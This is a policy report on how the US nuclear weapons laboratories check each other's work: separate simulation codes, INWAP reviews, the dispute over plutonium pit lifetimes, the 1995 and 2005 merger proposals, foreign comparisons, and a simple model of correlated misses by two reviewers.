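A second calculation is a much weaker check if both teams use the same program. Los Alamos and Livermore therefore write their own weapons codes, even when they run them on the same machine. Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, reports that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia shared Livermore's Sierra supercomputer equally, with Los Alamos and Sandia using encrypted connections. Mark Herrmann, who led weapons physics at Livermore, called keeping the codes separate "a very explicit decision".

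The laboratories' simulation programs differ in the scientific choices behind the code as well as in the code itself. To simulate an explosion, scientists have to choose which physical effects to include, turn them into equations and pick a numerical method for solving those equations approximately. No available method is clearly the best. If two teams make different choices and get the same result, that result probably does not depend on a quirk of either program.

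The laboratories also use different models of plutonium, one of the most complicated elements. A designer needs its equation of state, which gives the pressure in the metal at each density and temperature. Nobody can measure every combination that occurs in an exploding warhead, so scientists fill the gaps with theory. The laboratories do this in fundamentally different ways, according to the National Academies.

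When the two laboratories get similar results from different assumptions and methods, both tend to trust the results. When the results differ, the teams look for the cause. They could, for example, swap one part of the calculation at a time. Suppose Los Alamos predicted 100 units of yield and Livermore predicted 94. If the Los Alamos code gave 95 with Livermore's plutonium model, the difference between the plutonium models would explain about five of the six units, and the laboratories would know which property to measure next. The disagreement would be useful even if both predictions met the requirement.

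Agreement is still weaker evidence than it may appear, because both laboratories tune their models to the same old nuclear tests.

The separation also takes some effort to maintain. Many scientists and managers now move between the laboratories. A reviewer who spent ten years at the other laboratory knows where to look for problems there, but may also have helped write its code. The Department of Energy has encouraged the two laboratories to share codes and methods, which would presumably save money and make their results easier to compare. The National Academies reported concern that sharing could compromise the laboratories' independence, and recommended keeping independent design teams with different approaches.

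### The other reviews

INWAP and the red teams account for a small part of the reviewing. In 2015 the National Academies reported that each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year of nuclear weapons or weapons science. About 400 of these involved only the laboratory's own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly 200 more included people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and the remaining 200 included outsiders such as academics, military customers or British weapons scientists.

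These figures are approximate because the laboratories counted reviews differently, and adding them together could count joint reviews twice. Some reviews were little more than a conversation with colleagues, while others took weeks of preparation. Outside the annual assessment and the life extension programmes, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules about when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings. The National Academies recommended short written guidance, with stricter reviews for more important work.

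Refurbished warheads get a more formal review. While the designers are still comparing options, officials set up a review team with experts from the other design laboratory and the Department of Defense. The two sides plan the later reviews together. Los Alamos also comments on Livermore's new W87-1 as part of the laboratories' yearly exchanges.

Sandia has no equivalent laboratory to check its work. It has an internal assessment group, whose members serve for up to three years and report to the director. The group is separate from the projects it reviews, but all its members work for Sandia.

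### Is it still rivalry?

Some current and former directors told the National Academies that INWAP works because neither laboratory wins or loses. No funding decision depends on the result, and neither laboratory can take over the other's warhead by finding a fault in it. Designers therefore have less reason to hide awkward data or fight every criticism. The reviewers also learn methods they can use on their own weapons.

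In the mid-2000s, shortly before INWAP began, the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticised its opponent's design at a large meeting attended by defence officials and NNSA staff. The criticism substantially improved both designs, but it left the laboratories with "deep-seated negative feelings" and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. The National Academies concluded that the scientists should have been able to criticise each other's work, and reply, before anyone presented it to the customer. The contest suggests that adversarial review can find faults, but can also damage the relationship on which later reviews depend.

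INWAP is much gentler than the old rivalry. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist could joke that the Soviets were the competition but Los Alamos was the enemy. Bartman writes that the laboratories now collaborate more than they compete, and Livermore needs Los Alamos to make the pits and detonators for the W87-1. Reis believed that scientists at different laboratories would compete under any arrangement, and he told the senators that one laboratory could not do the job alone. Professional pride probably preserves some competition, since no designer wants a visitor from the other laboratory to find an elementary mistake.

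This milder relationship is probably enough to catch errors in physics or programming. A separate model can reveal them whether or not the people who built it dislike those they are checking, and cooperation makes it easier to find out why results differ. INWAP is less suited to catching a laboratory that exaggerates, because the director of the laboratory under review chooses the issues and hears the results. In the X-ray laser dispute, a Los Alamos team working under these rules would have reported to Roger Batzel, the Livermore director who had preferred that Woodruff not send his warnings to Washington.

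Reviewers might also go easy on each other, since each laboratory will judge the other's warheads again next year. In 1999, Agnew and colleagues told the laboratory directors to provide "adequate resources and incentives to find potential failure modes". INWAP supplies people and computing time, but a team that finds a serious fault does not win its laboratory a new warhead or funding.

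## Which errors have the cross-checks caught since 1992?

Reviewers have improved the laboratories' understanding of plutonium and strengthened some designs, but the public record contains few cases in which they overturned an important conclusion. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how many errors the reviewers missed. Most of the evidence comes from the National Academies' 2015 study. The best-documented disagreement is over how long a warhead's plutonium pit will last.

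### The National Academies' verdict

Congress ordered the National Academies study in its defence act for the 2013 budget year, and NNSA paid for it. When the committee's co-chairs presented the findings to a House subcommittee in January 2016, they said one of its tasks had been to assess known cases in which peer review and design competition had "succeeded or failed in finding problems". Most of the fourteen members came from universities and industry. One member, Michael Anastasio, was director of Los Alamos when the two design laboratories set up INWAP, their yearly assessments of each other's warheads, so he was reviewing a process he had helped to create.

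The National Academies called peer review at all three laboratories "healthy and robust" but found "not many examples" in which it had led to a major change of course. They thought this was partly because the laboratories' teams are good and usually get things right. They added that a list of successes and failures leaves out much of the benefit, which comes while a team is preparing for a review.

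A designer who expects expert critics has to organize the argument, rerun the calculations and re-examine the results. Most mistakes are subtle, and the committee thought that designers were more likely than reviewers to notice them, perhaps when a frame of a simulation did not look quite right. It suggested that this preparation "may be the most important benefit" of peer review. If so, a rival laboratory can help prevent errors even when its reviewers find none. But a strict colleague at the designer's own laboratory might prompt almost as much care, and the committee did not try to separate the effect of a rival from that of any competent reviewer.

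The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples.

### The cases behind the verdict

The National Academies describe three examples, supplied by the laboratories, in which outside reviewers were valuable. Los Alamos and Livermore settled some old differences over how plutonium behaves, a British reviewer found a mathematical error in Sandia's work, and someone who had worked on nuclear fuel suggested a better way to study ageing pits. The two design laboratories corrected each other only in the first case. The critics in the other two came from outside the American weapons laboratories and had not worked on weapons systems.

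Reviews within a single laboratory also found significant faults in designs and production. At Sandia, teams reviewing the B61-12 bomb for savings found a way to reuse some components that saved more than $1 billion. Other internal reviews found deteriorating parts, but production staff did not always fix the problem completely. In one case, raised during a discussion of an igniter for the B61, the reviewers' evidence was too weak to persuade the production team to spend money on a full repair. The committee could still credit the review with finding the problem, but a more rigorous review would have benefited the weapon.

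Surprisingly, the committee claimed that nuclear tests would have found or solved "few, if any" of these cases. A test shows whether one device worked on one day, but often not why, and it cannot show how the same device will perform in thirty years. But during the Cold War, tests revealed faults that no reviewer had predicted, such as the W80's failure at low temperatures. Peer review and testing therefore seem to catch largely different errors, in which case more review cannot fully make up for the loss of tests.

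### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

No one can work out how often reviewers miss mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there were. Suppose reviewers found ten serious errors in a decade. They would have missed only one if the designers had made eleven, but three-quarters of them if the designers had made forty, and an outsider would see the same list of ten either way.

Before 1992, tests provided some of the missing information. Livermore's managers relied on them in 1987 when they counted 15 troubled designs out of 41. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for the years since. The rate is probably lower now, because the laboratories had already fixed many of the faults and today's warheads have been in service for decades, but this is an inference.

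The absence of known failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A flaw that reviewers missed becomes known only if something later exposes it. Inspectors might find a corroded part, but an error in the physics of the explosion could stay hidden indefinitely. If a later review exposed it, the laboratories could reasonably call that a success for peer review.

The laboratories also had some choice over what the committee saw. The co-chairs said NNSA "went out of its way" to provide full information, and there is no sign that anyone hid a failure. But people asked for examples of useful reviews tend to remember the ones that worked, and the public cannot search the classified files for others.

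The small number of major corrections is equally hard to interpret. Each laboratory held hundreds of reviews a year, but there were only a handful of major corrections over two decades. This could mean that the designers rarely make serious mistakes or that the reviewers tend to share the designers' assumptions. The committee's members, who knew the work far better than any outsider, preferred the first explanation but had no independent way to rule out the second.

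### Two models of plutonium

Los Alamos and Livermore corrected each other over their different equations of state for plutonium, which they use to predict how a pit will behave as explosives compress it.

According to the National Academies, the two laboratories closely examined how well each approach fitted the experimental data. This resolved some long-standing differences and gave them a "deeper and joint understanding" of the metal, which reduced the uncertainty in their simulations of the whole nuclear package.

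Neither laboratory seems to have been simply wrong. Each model presumably fitted some measurements better than the other. A laboratory working alone might have concluded from its own model's fit that it understood plutonium well enough. Because a second model fitted the data about as well but gave different answers elsewhere, the scientists knew the data had not settled the question.

The agreement also has a drawback, because if the laboratories now use more similar descriptions of plutonium, a mistake in what they share would affect both sets of predictions. That risk is probably worth taking if experiments led them to agree, but not if they merely compromised between their earlier descriptions.

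### How long does a pit last?

Plutonium damages itself as it decays. The decaying atoms knock others out of place, displacing more than half the atoms in the metal in any ten-year period, according to *Plutonium Pit Production* (Spaulding, 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group. The decay also produces helium, which collects in tiny bubbles. Many of the displaced atoms settle back into position, which repairs some of the damage.

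During the Cold War, how long pits lasted hardly mattered, because the government kept replacing old warheads with new ones. NNSA later assumed that a pit would last 45 to 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*. The main pit factory closed in 1989, and most of the pits in today's warheads date from the late 1970s and the 1980s. If the assumption were right, the country would need a large new factory soon.

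Los Alamos and Livermore began a joint study of ageing in 1997. They used records of old nuclear tests on pits of different ages, computer simulation, and laboratory work on plutonium, including samples that scientists had aged artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster.

#### The 2006 estimates

In November 2006 NNSA announced that the laboratories had found minimum lifetimes of at least 85 years for most pits, in a statement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006). NNSA gave one figure for both laboratories and did not publish their separate estimates, so the public could not see how much those estimates differed.

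NNSA had also asked JASON, a group of outside scientists, to check the work. JASON heard briefings from the laboratories from 2004 and looked at the nearly finished assessment in June 2006. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the unclassified version of JASON's report, called the laboratories' method scientifically valid. It said that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories already had ways to deal with the shorter minimum lifetimes.

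JASON also asked for more work. The laboratories had measured the strength of aged plutonium by deforming it slowly, but an explosion deforms it extremely fast, so it was unclear how well the measurements applied to a weapon. Most urgently, JASON recommended that the laboratories have the estimates for several warheads peer reviewed within weeks. The laboratories had largely done so by the time the report came out.

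#### Why a lifetime is hard to agree on

JASON defined a pit's lifetime using QMU, the method that compares a weapon's margin with the uncertainty about it. The pit reaches the end of its life when the margin has shrunk, or the uncertainty has grown, until the two are equal. In the simplest case, where scientists know exactly how fast ageing reduces the margin, the lifetime is

T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

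where M₀ is the margin of a new pit, U₀ is the uncertainty about it, and S is the margin lost each year.

Suppose one team calculates a margin of 30 units with an uncertainty of 15, and another calculates a margin of 22 with an uncertainty of 20. Both agree that ageing removes 0.1 units a year. The pit would last 150 years by the first team's figures but only 20 by the second's, because the teams disagree about the margin and uncertainty when the weapon was new.

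Suppose the first team also thinks its rate of ageing could be wrong by 0.1 units a year. Adding that uncertainty directly to the original one gives a lifetime of 75 years, while combining the two by the usual square-root rule for independent errors gives about 113. Hemley and colleagues warned that different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes for weapons with low margins. This is one reason a single published number can hide a real disagreement.

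#### The disagreement that followed

In 2012 Livermore announced that its artificially aged samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years without showing any defect likely to impair a weapon. NW&M Monitor's *Lawrence Livermore Analysis Suggests 150-Year Plutonium Life* reported that Livermore chemist Pat Allen said the country could save tens of billions of dollars on a new factory in the near term.

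Los Alamos objected that Livermore had tested small samples of plutonium rather than whole pits, according to NW&M Monitor's *Los Alamos Says Pu Study Doesn’t Negate Need for Pit Manufacturing*. It did not dispute the measurements. It mainly criticised the Los Alamos Study Group, a local organisation that opposes making new pits and had used the result in its campaign. In *Los Alamos Talking points*, the laboratory complained that the group's interpretation went "well beyond the actual data and evidence".

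The objection was fair, since a pit contains other materials that can corrode or react with the plutonium. But Los Alamos was also the only place in the country that could make pits for weapons, so it had more to lose than Livermore if people decided new pits were unnecessary.

By 2018 the disagreement was more open. *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (Physics Today, 2018) quotes Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, as saying of JASON's 2006 findings, "We disagree significantly". He worried about how plutonium interacts with the rest of the weapon, and whether an old pit would survive a burst of neutrons from an enemy's defences as well as a new one would.

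Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium specialist and former Los Alamos director, said that scientists at the two laboratories had disagreed but came under pressure to reach a consensus that JASON could review, and that this left important questions unresolved. This is one participant's account, and he already disliked the conclusion. If he is right, the laboratories gave up some of the benefit of having two teams, because JASON would have learned more from two separate estimates and the reasons they differed than from one agreed estimate.

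| Year | Source of the estimate | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | NNSA's working assumption | 45 to 60 years |
| 2006 | Los Alamos and Livermore jointly | At least 85 years for most pits |
| 2006 | JASON | More than 100 years for most types |
| 2008 | Secretaries of Energy and Defense | Minimum of 85 to 100 years, depending on type |
| 2012 | Livermore | No serious defects in plutonium samples at an equivalent age of 150 years |
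| 2019 | JASON | No new figure; no "impending issues" |
| 2026 | JASON | No new figure in the public summary; "aging slowly" |

#### The outsider's suggestion

The National Academies reported in 2015 that, until fairly recently, Los Alamos and Livermore had disagreed about how much pit ageing mattered, and each was designing experiments to find out. Then someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested an approach that helped explain how ageing affects a pit's performance and lifetime. Both laboratories adopted it.

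Livermore staff told the committee this story, and neither the person's name nor the method is public. A fuel specialist could plausibly help, because fuel, like a pit, suffers radiation damage for years. One early fear about pits was void swelling, an expansion that engineers already knew from reactor materials, though JASON found no evidence of it in aged plutonium. Two excellent weapons laboratories could easily lack experience that is common in a neighbouring field, and a third might have lacked it too.

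The suggestion did not end the argument, as Wallace's and Hecker's remarks three years later make clear.

#### JASON returns to the question

Congress asked for another review in the 2019 budget year. The request was too broad for one summer, so JASON first wrote a short letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to the Senate with separate responses from Los Alamos and Livermore. JASON found no immediate problem, but said that the laboratories had given too little priority to research on ageing over the previous decade. It urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible", partly because a factory would take so long to build that some pits would reach eighty years old even if everything went well.

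Hecker and Spaulding interpreted the lack of research on pit ageing differently. Hecker blamed JASON's reassuring 2006 report for a "dramatic decline" in the work. Spaulding argued that officials would have funded more research if ageing had really been their reason for wanting new pits. He pointed out that plans for 80 pits a year dated from 2009 and 2010, well before JASON's letter.

JASON also warned that the computer codes scientists use to predict how aged pits will perform might be outside the range in which they are valid. A second laboratory cannot easily solve this problem. Livermore can check a Los Alamos prediction with a separate code, but neither laboratory has data from a nuclear test of an eighty-year-old pit to check either code against.

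NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, which GAO has described for Congress. JASON reviewed the first five years of results in a study dated 25 March 2026. The unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), says that scientists had begun to observe some ageing effects after 2010, but that the changes were gradual and did not "call into question present weapons performance". JASON expected updated assessments for each type of weapon by the 2030 budget year, despite delays to a new machine to X-ray plutonium experiments.

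JASON called certain statistical analyses "difficult, and risky", especially those based on old data collected for other purposes. It wanted clear documentation and rigorous outside review before anyone used such analyses for important decisions. Hecker had said in 2018 that a new interpretation of underground experiments by Los Alamos researchers suggested that pit lifetimes needed revision. JASON did not name that work, but its warning would apply to any similar use of old results.

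### JASON and the control of bad news

JASON can check both laboratories at once and has no pit factory to fill, but it cannot decide who reads its findings.

In July 2026, NNSA responded to a Freedom of Information Act request for the 2026 summary by blacking out all of its text, although the document was marked unclassified, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). NNSA released the text on 7 August but still withheld the full study, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

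## Can a weapons programme do without a second laboratory?

Britain, France and China each appear to rely on a single organisation to design their nuclear weapons. In 1995, a task force proposed moving Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos, which would have left the United States with a single design laboratory too. Officials kept both laboratories, mainly because they had just decided to give up nuclear tests, and partly because closing one would have saved little.

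### The case for one laboratory

A second laboratory needs its own expensive equipment. Los Alamos and Livermore each have a large facility where scientists use explosives to crush a dummy pit and photograph it with X-rays. In 2005 both also had powerful supercomputers and did research on quantities of plutonium large enough to need armed guards. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Recommendations for the Nuclear Weapons Complex of the Future* (2005) put the cost of physical security at nearly 15 per cent of the weapons budget.

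The board's task force also complained about the effort that went into winning work. It found that the three laboratories took about two-thirds of the weapons budget and set their own requirements to justify new buildings, "in the fear that one laboratory may become superior", while the factories used antiquated equipment in buildings from the Second World War. If that is right, the rivalry took some money that could have gone to the factories. In 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, made a related complaint that the science of the past thirty years, though essential, came "at the expense of production" (Salem, 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*). He did not blame competition between the laboratories.

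Some critics doubt that the country even gets an independent check for its money. In 1996 the Los Alamos Study Group, the local organisation that opposes making new pits, argued that the two laboratories' reviews served more to protect each other's funding than to provide objective criticism. It wanted Livermore's weapons work to move to Los Alamos. Mello (2014), of the same group, accepted that peer review was good but said that too much duplication led to "entrepreneurial mission inflation", in which laboratories invent new work for themselves.

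The 1996 charge seems too strong, given how hard the laboratories fought over the X-ray laser and later the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Mello's version is harder to answer, because a laboratory can criticize its rival honestly and still ask for more buildings than the country needs.

Some of the duplication also makes the check possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration*, a 2006 analysis of the board's proposals, reports the view of the system's supporters that each laboratory needs similar resources to challenge the other. The board had suggested putting all the most powerful computers at one site. That would have cut running costs, but a failed connection could have stopped work at every laboratory, and the managers of a single centre might have replaced their machines less often.

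### The Galvin task force

In 1995, a task force advising Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary on the future of her department's laboratories proposed moving Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos over about five years. Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, led the task force. The Cold War had ended, the stockpile was shrinking, and Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven remaining warhead designs. Under the proposal, Livermore would concentrate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It would also keep enough design expertise to review Los Alamos's work for several years while the government developed other kinds of peer review.

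Galvin's group agreed that the ageing warheads would always need independent assessment, but it thought there were many ways to arrange this and that peer review alone did not justify a second design laboratory. However, reviewers who no longer design or maintain warheads would probably lose their skills, so a panel of retired Livermore designers might have worked well in 2000 but not in 2020.

O'Leary at first favoured the plan, but by September she had changed her mind. Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* reports her explanation that the merger would have saved just under $50 million a year. Stockpile maintenance was due to cost about $4 billion in the 1996 budget year, so the saving would have been a little over 1 per cent. Presumably it was so small because Los Alamos would have had to hire people to look after Livermore's warheads.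 O'Leary said that keeping all three laboratories "is the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing".

The Department of Defense, the laboratories' customer, also objected. O'Leary told reporters that it was "not comfortable" without an independent review function apart from Los Alamos, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995). A University of California advisory panel had recommended keeping three laboratories for about ten years, because the science of maintaining warheads without tests was still immature. The university ran both design laboratories, so it was hardly neutral, but its argument was reasonable.

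President Clinton had another reason to keep the laboratories' support. In August 1995 he decided to seek a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He said in the White House's *Federal Laboratory Reform* (1995) that he could do so because O'Leary and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the weapons without testing. Six weeks after that decision, he declared all three laboratories essential. Closing the weapons side of one of them so soon after relying on its director's assurance would have been awkward.

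Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, thought the decision had more to do with politics than with science or defence. Another Republican, Roscoe Bartlett, complained that O'Leary had let her department evaluate its own programmes. Galvin himself called it "a judgment call". The critics had a point about who did the evaluating, but the Pentagon would have had to rely on the warheads, and it wanted a second opinion regardless of whether that saved jobs at Livermore.

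### The 2005 advisory board study

The University of California panel's ten years were almost up when Congress returned to the question. A House committee asked for a study by outsiders because earlier reviews by insiders had given the "predictable but not very credible" advice to keep everything. The Secretary of Energy's advisory board set up a task force of six under David Overskei, a consultant. One member, a retired deputy director of Sandia, was not an outsider.

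The task force said that the country needed all three laboratories for the time being, to certify the Reliable Replacement Warhead without a nuclear test. It said that whether the country needed two physics laboratories in the long run would depend on "overall Complex performance and needs". It wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to compete for each new design and then cooperate on the winner. It also wanted them to share their large experimental facilities and close the redundant ones.

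The task force's largest proposal was a single new factory for all work with significant amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service summarises the estimated cost of the whole plan as an extra $10 billion by 2015, followed by savings of $25 billion by 2030. The savings depended mainly on cheaper production, better security and new business practices, so these figures are weak evidence of what it costs to have two design laboratories. The task force's preferred option did not include staff cuts at the laboratories in the near term.

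The Congressional Research Service doubted the savings because lawsuits and environmental reviews could delay the new factory, and the department's building projects usually cost more than it expected. The service also noted that closing sites might meet "fatal political opposition". According to AIP, Senator Pete Domenici, whose state of New Mexico is home to Los Alamos and Sandia, had already written language for a Senate spending bill that would have blocked any action on the recommendations before October 2006.

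NNSA took a middle course. In April 2006 its head of defence programmes told a House subcommittee that the agency would keep two independent design centres but share lasers, X-ray machines and other major facilities. It would also move research on large quantities of plutonium to one site, and Livermore had shipped out its larger quantities by 2012. *Statement of Thomas P. D'Agostino* (D'Agostino, 2006) says both centres were needed because independent peer review requires "intellectual competition", which was critically important while the country was not testing.

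Campaign groups still wanted deeper cuts. A plan from the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups (NRDC 2009) would have reduced weapons research even at Los Alamos. The laboratory would have kept its ability to inspect and certify warheads, but its pit production would have been on standby. The groups proposed this as part of a move to a much smaller nuclear arsenal, which would have needed less checking of any kind.

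### What the second laboratory costs now

The table shows the administration's budget requests for 2027. The Los Alamos figures come from *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Livermore's total comes from Tri-Valley CAREs' *Huge Increase for “Modernizing” Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*, and its weapons figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

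| Laboratory | Current warheads and bombs | Total request | Nuclear weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | W76, W78, W88, B61 | about $7 billion | about $6 billion |
| Livermore | W80, W87, B83 | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

Los Alamos's budget is larger partly because it makes pits. The national request for nuclear weapons work is about $27.4 billion, $7 billion more than in 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Livermore's share is about a tenth. Merging the laboratories would save less than that, since somebody would still have to maintain Livermore's three weapon types and finish its new designs.

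A merger would also be more disruptive now than in 1995. Livermore is responsible for three of seven weapon types, compared with four of eleven then, and it is designing the W87-1 for the Sentinel, the country's next land-based missile. Its director, Kim Budil, described the W87-1 at a forum covered in *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* (MacInnes, 2026). Livermore's designers have been reading the original build books from the old pit factory to learn how workers there made pits.

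Much of the planned spending on equipment is not duplication either. GAO counted 46 planned investments in scientific facilities, including eleven at Los Alamos, eleven at Sandia and nine at Livermore. Upgrading Livermore's laser could cost between $535 million and $1 billion, and modernising a particle accelerator at Los Alamos could cost about the same. The two machines do different jobs, so a programme with only one laboratory would probably still want both.

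The $50 million that O'Leary estimated a merger would save is roughly $100 million in today's money. NNSA estimates that its current warhead programmes will cost between about $100 million and $28 billion each, so a second laboratory could pay for itself by preventing one expensive mistake every decade or so. We cannot tell from the public record whether it does. Even so, the cost argument for a merger looks weak unless the real saving is many times larger than O'Leary's estimate.

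### Sandia's attempts at independence

Sandia has no full peer, because no other American laboratory designs the whole range of non-nuclear parts. It has tried several ways to get an independent view from its own staff.

In the 1980s the laboratory set up a Surety Assessment Center, a full-time team that checked safety, reliability and the controls against unauthorised use. The team reported to the laboratory's director and deputy director, not to the designers whose work it criticised. Its successor still reports to the director.

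In the 1990s Sandia also relied on the distance between its New Mexico and California sites. Each had its own weapons organisation, which could review the other's work. This was a smaller version of the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, within one company and under one director. The National Academies describe the arrangement as effective, based on a presentation by Sandia.

The separation did not last, and Sandia now spreads its weapons work across both sites as one programme. It moved some work from New Mexico to California because the California site had too little design work to keep its experts in practice. That was a sensible way to save the smaller team, but engineers who share a programme are less independent critics of each other's work. An internal rival needs a steady supply of real work, which managers have to keep funding even when one team could do everything.

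Sandia also invites some outsiders. It has an advisory board with members from the Air Force, the Navy and the design laboratories, and some of its review panels consist entirely of outside experts. Written guidance that Sandia completed in September 2014 called for outsiders to take part widely in its internal reviews. But when the National Academies' committee questioned staff that same month, it found that reviews of components and subsystems only occasionally included outsiders. One reason may be that few people outside Sandia know enough about these parts.

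#### The error that Sandia missed

The mathematical error concerned a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a weapon. Sandia's presentation to the committee referred to "unique signals", which are patterns of electrical pulses that indicate to a safety switch that someone intends to use the weapon. Engineers choose patterns that a fire, a lightning strike or a crushed cable is very unlikely to produce.

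An expert from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), who had not worked on weapons systems, found an error that Sandia's staff and in-house reviewers had missed. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. The public account does not describe the error or how dangerous it was.

Capable engineers could miss such a mistake. Suppose a signal has 24 pulses, each of one of two kinds. If a damaged circuit produced each pulse at random, the chance of getting the right pattern on one attempt would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. But a damaged circuit might tend to repeat its last pulse or alternate between the two kinds. Some patterns would then be far more likely than the calculation suggests, even if every switch had passed its tests.

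Sandia can test its parts, but tests are little help in checking a claim that something will almost never happen, because nobody can stage millions of accidents. For such claims, Sandia depends on reasoning and review almost as much as Los Alamos and Livermore do.

The case is evidence that internal reviewers with direct access to the director can still miss an error that an outsider sees. It is weaker evidence for a second Sandia, because the person who found the error had no weapons experience, and a good mathematician with a security clearance might have done just as well. Nobody has said how many errors Sandia's own reviewers caught first.

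### How other countries arrange it

#### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union opened its first design centre in 1946 at Sarov, a closed town east of Moscow that officials called Arzamas-16. In 1955 it opened a second, Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, much further from Western bombers, and staffed it partly with scientists from Sarov. The usual explanation is that the government wanted a reserve in case an attack destroyed the first centre, more design capacity, and some competition. As with Livermore, checking the older centre's calculations does not seem to have been a main purpose.

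The two centres offered rival designs to the same ministry and tested them. In 1962 this competition led to a test that Andrei Sakharov, one of the country's best designers and later a dissident, tried to stop. Sakharov, who worked at Sarov, wrote in his memoirs that each centre had a powerful device ready, and that the two were so similar that he thought testing both would teach them almost nothing. He expected fallout from the second test to kill people. He appealed to the minister and then to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but the test went ahead.

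Russia kept both weapons laboratories after the Soviet Union collapsed, even in the 1990s, when it struggled to pay their staff. Officials may have valued having two, or they may only have found it too difficult to close a town built around a laboratory.

#### Britain

Britain has one weapons establishment, AWE, with its main site at Aldermaston. A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States exchange information about nuclear weapon design, and after 1962 Britain conducted its nuclear tests jointly with the Americans in Nevada. AWE's experts sit on some American review panels, and American experts review British work in return.

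So Britain can consult a second laboratory, but only in another country. This costs much less than building one, and the Sandia case suggests that the Americans benefit too. But the arrangement depends on an ally's goodwill, and because the two countries have shared designs and test data for decades, an American reviewer may bring a less fresh view than one would expect from a foreigner.

#### France and China

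France designs its warheads in the military division of its Atomic Energy Commission, which has several sites under one management. Its final series of nuclear tests ended in January 1996. For its newer warheads it adopted a design concept tested in that series, with generous margins so that moderate errors in the simulations would matter less. France and Britain share a building at Valduc, in Burgundy, for X-raying explosive experiments, but each country runs its own experiments and keeps its own results. They share the cost of the equipment but do not necessarily check each other's warheads.

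The China Academy of Engineering Physics, based in Mianyang, Sichuan, designs China's nuclear weapons. Much of the theoretical work takes place at one of its institutes in Beijing. China had two groups in the early 1960s, when physicists at a separate atomic energy institute studied the theory of a hydrogen bomb while the main weapons organisation concentrated on a fission bomb. The government brought them together in 1965, and China tested a full hydrogen bomb two years later. Public sources do not show whether the academy now has competing teams.

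#### What the comparison can show

Britain, France and China all built hydrogen bombs that worked in tests, so a country does not need two permanent laboratories to design one. It is much harder to say whether one laboratory can keep warheads reliable without tests. No country publishes a list of its errors, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a flaw in a British or French warhead could easily stay hidden.

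The countries also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a second laboratory. Britain has one type of warhead in service and France has two, while the United States has seven, so a single American laboratory would have more types to maintain. The two countries with a second laboratory also built by far the largest arsenals and carried out the most tests. If their weapons turned out to be more reliable, the extra money and test data might explain it.

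France prefers warheads with generous margins, and a second opinion matters less when a warhead can tolerate a mistake. D'Agostino told Congress that the compact American designs of the Cold War are relatively close to "cliffs" in performance. As long as the United States keeps those warheads and does not test them, it has more reason than France to pay for a second team.

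## When do two teams make different mistakes?

A second design laboratory is worth paying for only if it notices flaws that the first one missed. Two teams with the same training and evidence may overlook the same flaw. Computer scientists have measured how often this happens among programmers and among AI models. No such measurement seems to have been published for Los Alamos and Livermore, so the case for having both must rest partly on analogy.

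### A model of two checkers

Suppose two teams check a design, and each misses a given flaw with probability q. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one team's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both teams miss the flaw is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The q² term is the share of flaws that both teams would miss if their errors were independent. The remainder is the additional share that both miss because they think alike. The table assumes each team misses 20 per cent of flaws (q = 0.2).

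| Correlation (r) | Both teams miss | Share of one team's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

Two teams that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent if their misses were independent, but 12 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Making both teams better does not solve the problem, because the mistakes they share then account for more of the remaining danger. If each team missed only 1 per cent of flaws, independent teams would both miss one flaw in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they would both miss about one in 200, fifty times as many.

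Teams that never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some flaws are harder to see than others, and moving the teams further apart would not change this. If both teams always catch half of the flaws and each independently misses 40 per cent of the rest, each team misses 20 per cent overall, as before. But 8 per cent of flaws get past both teams, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.25.

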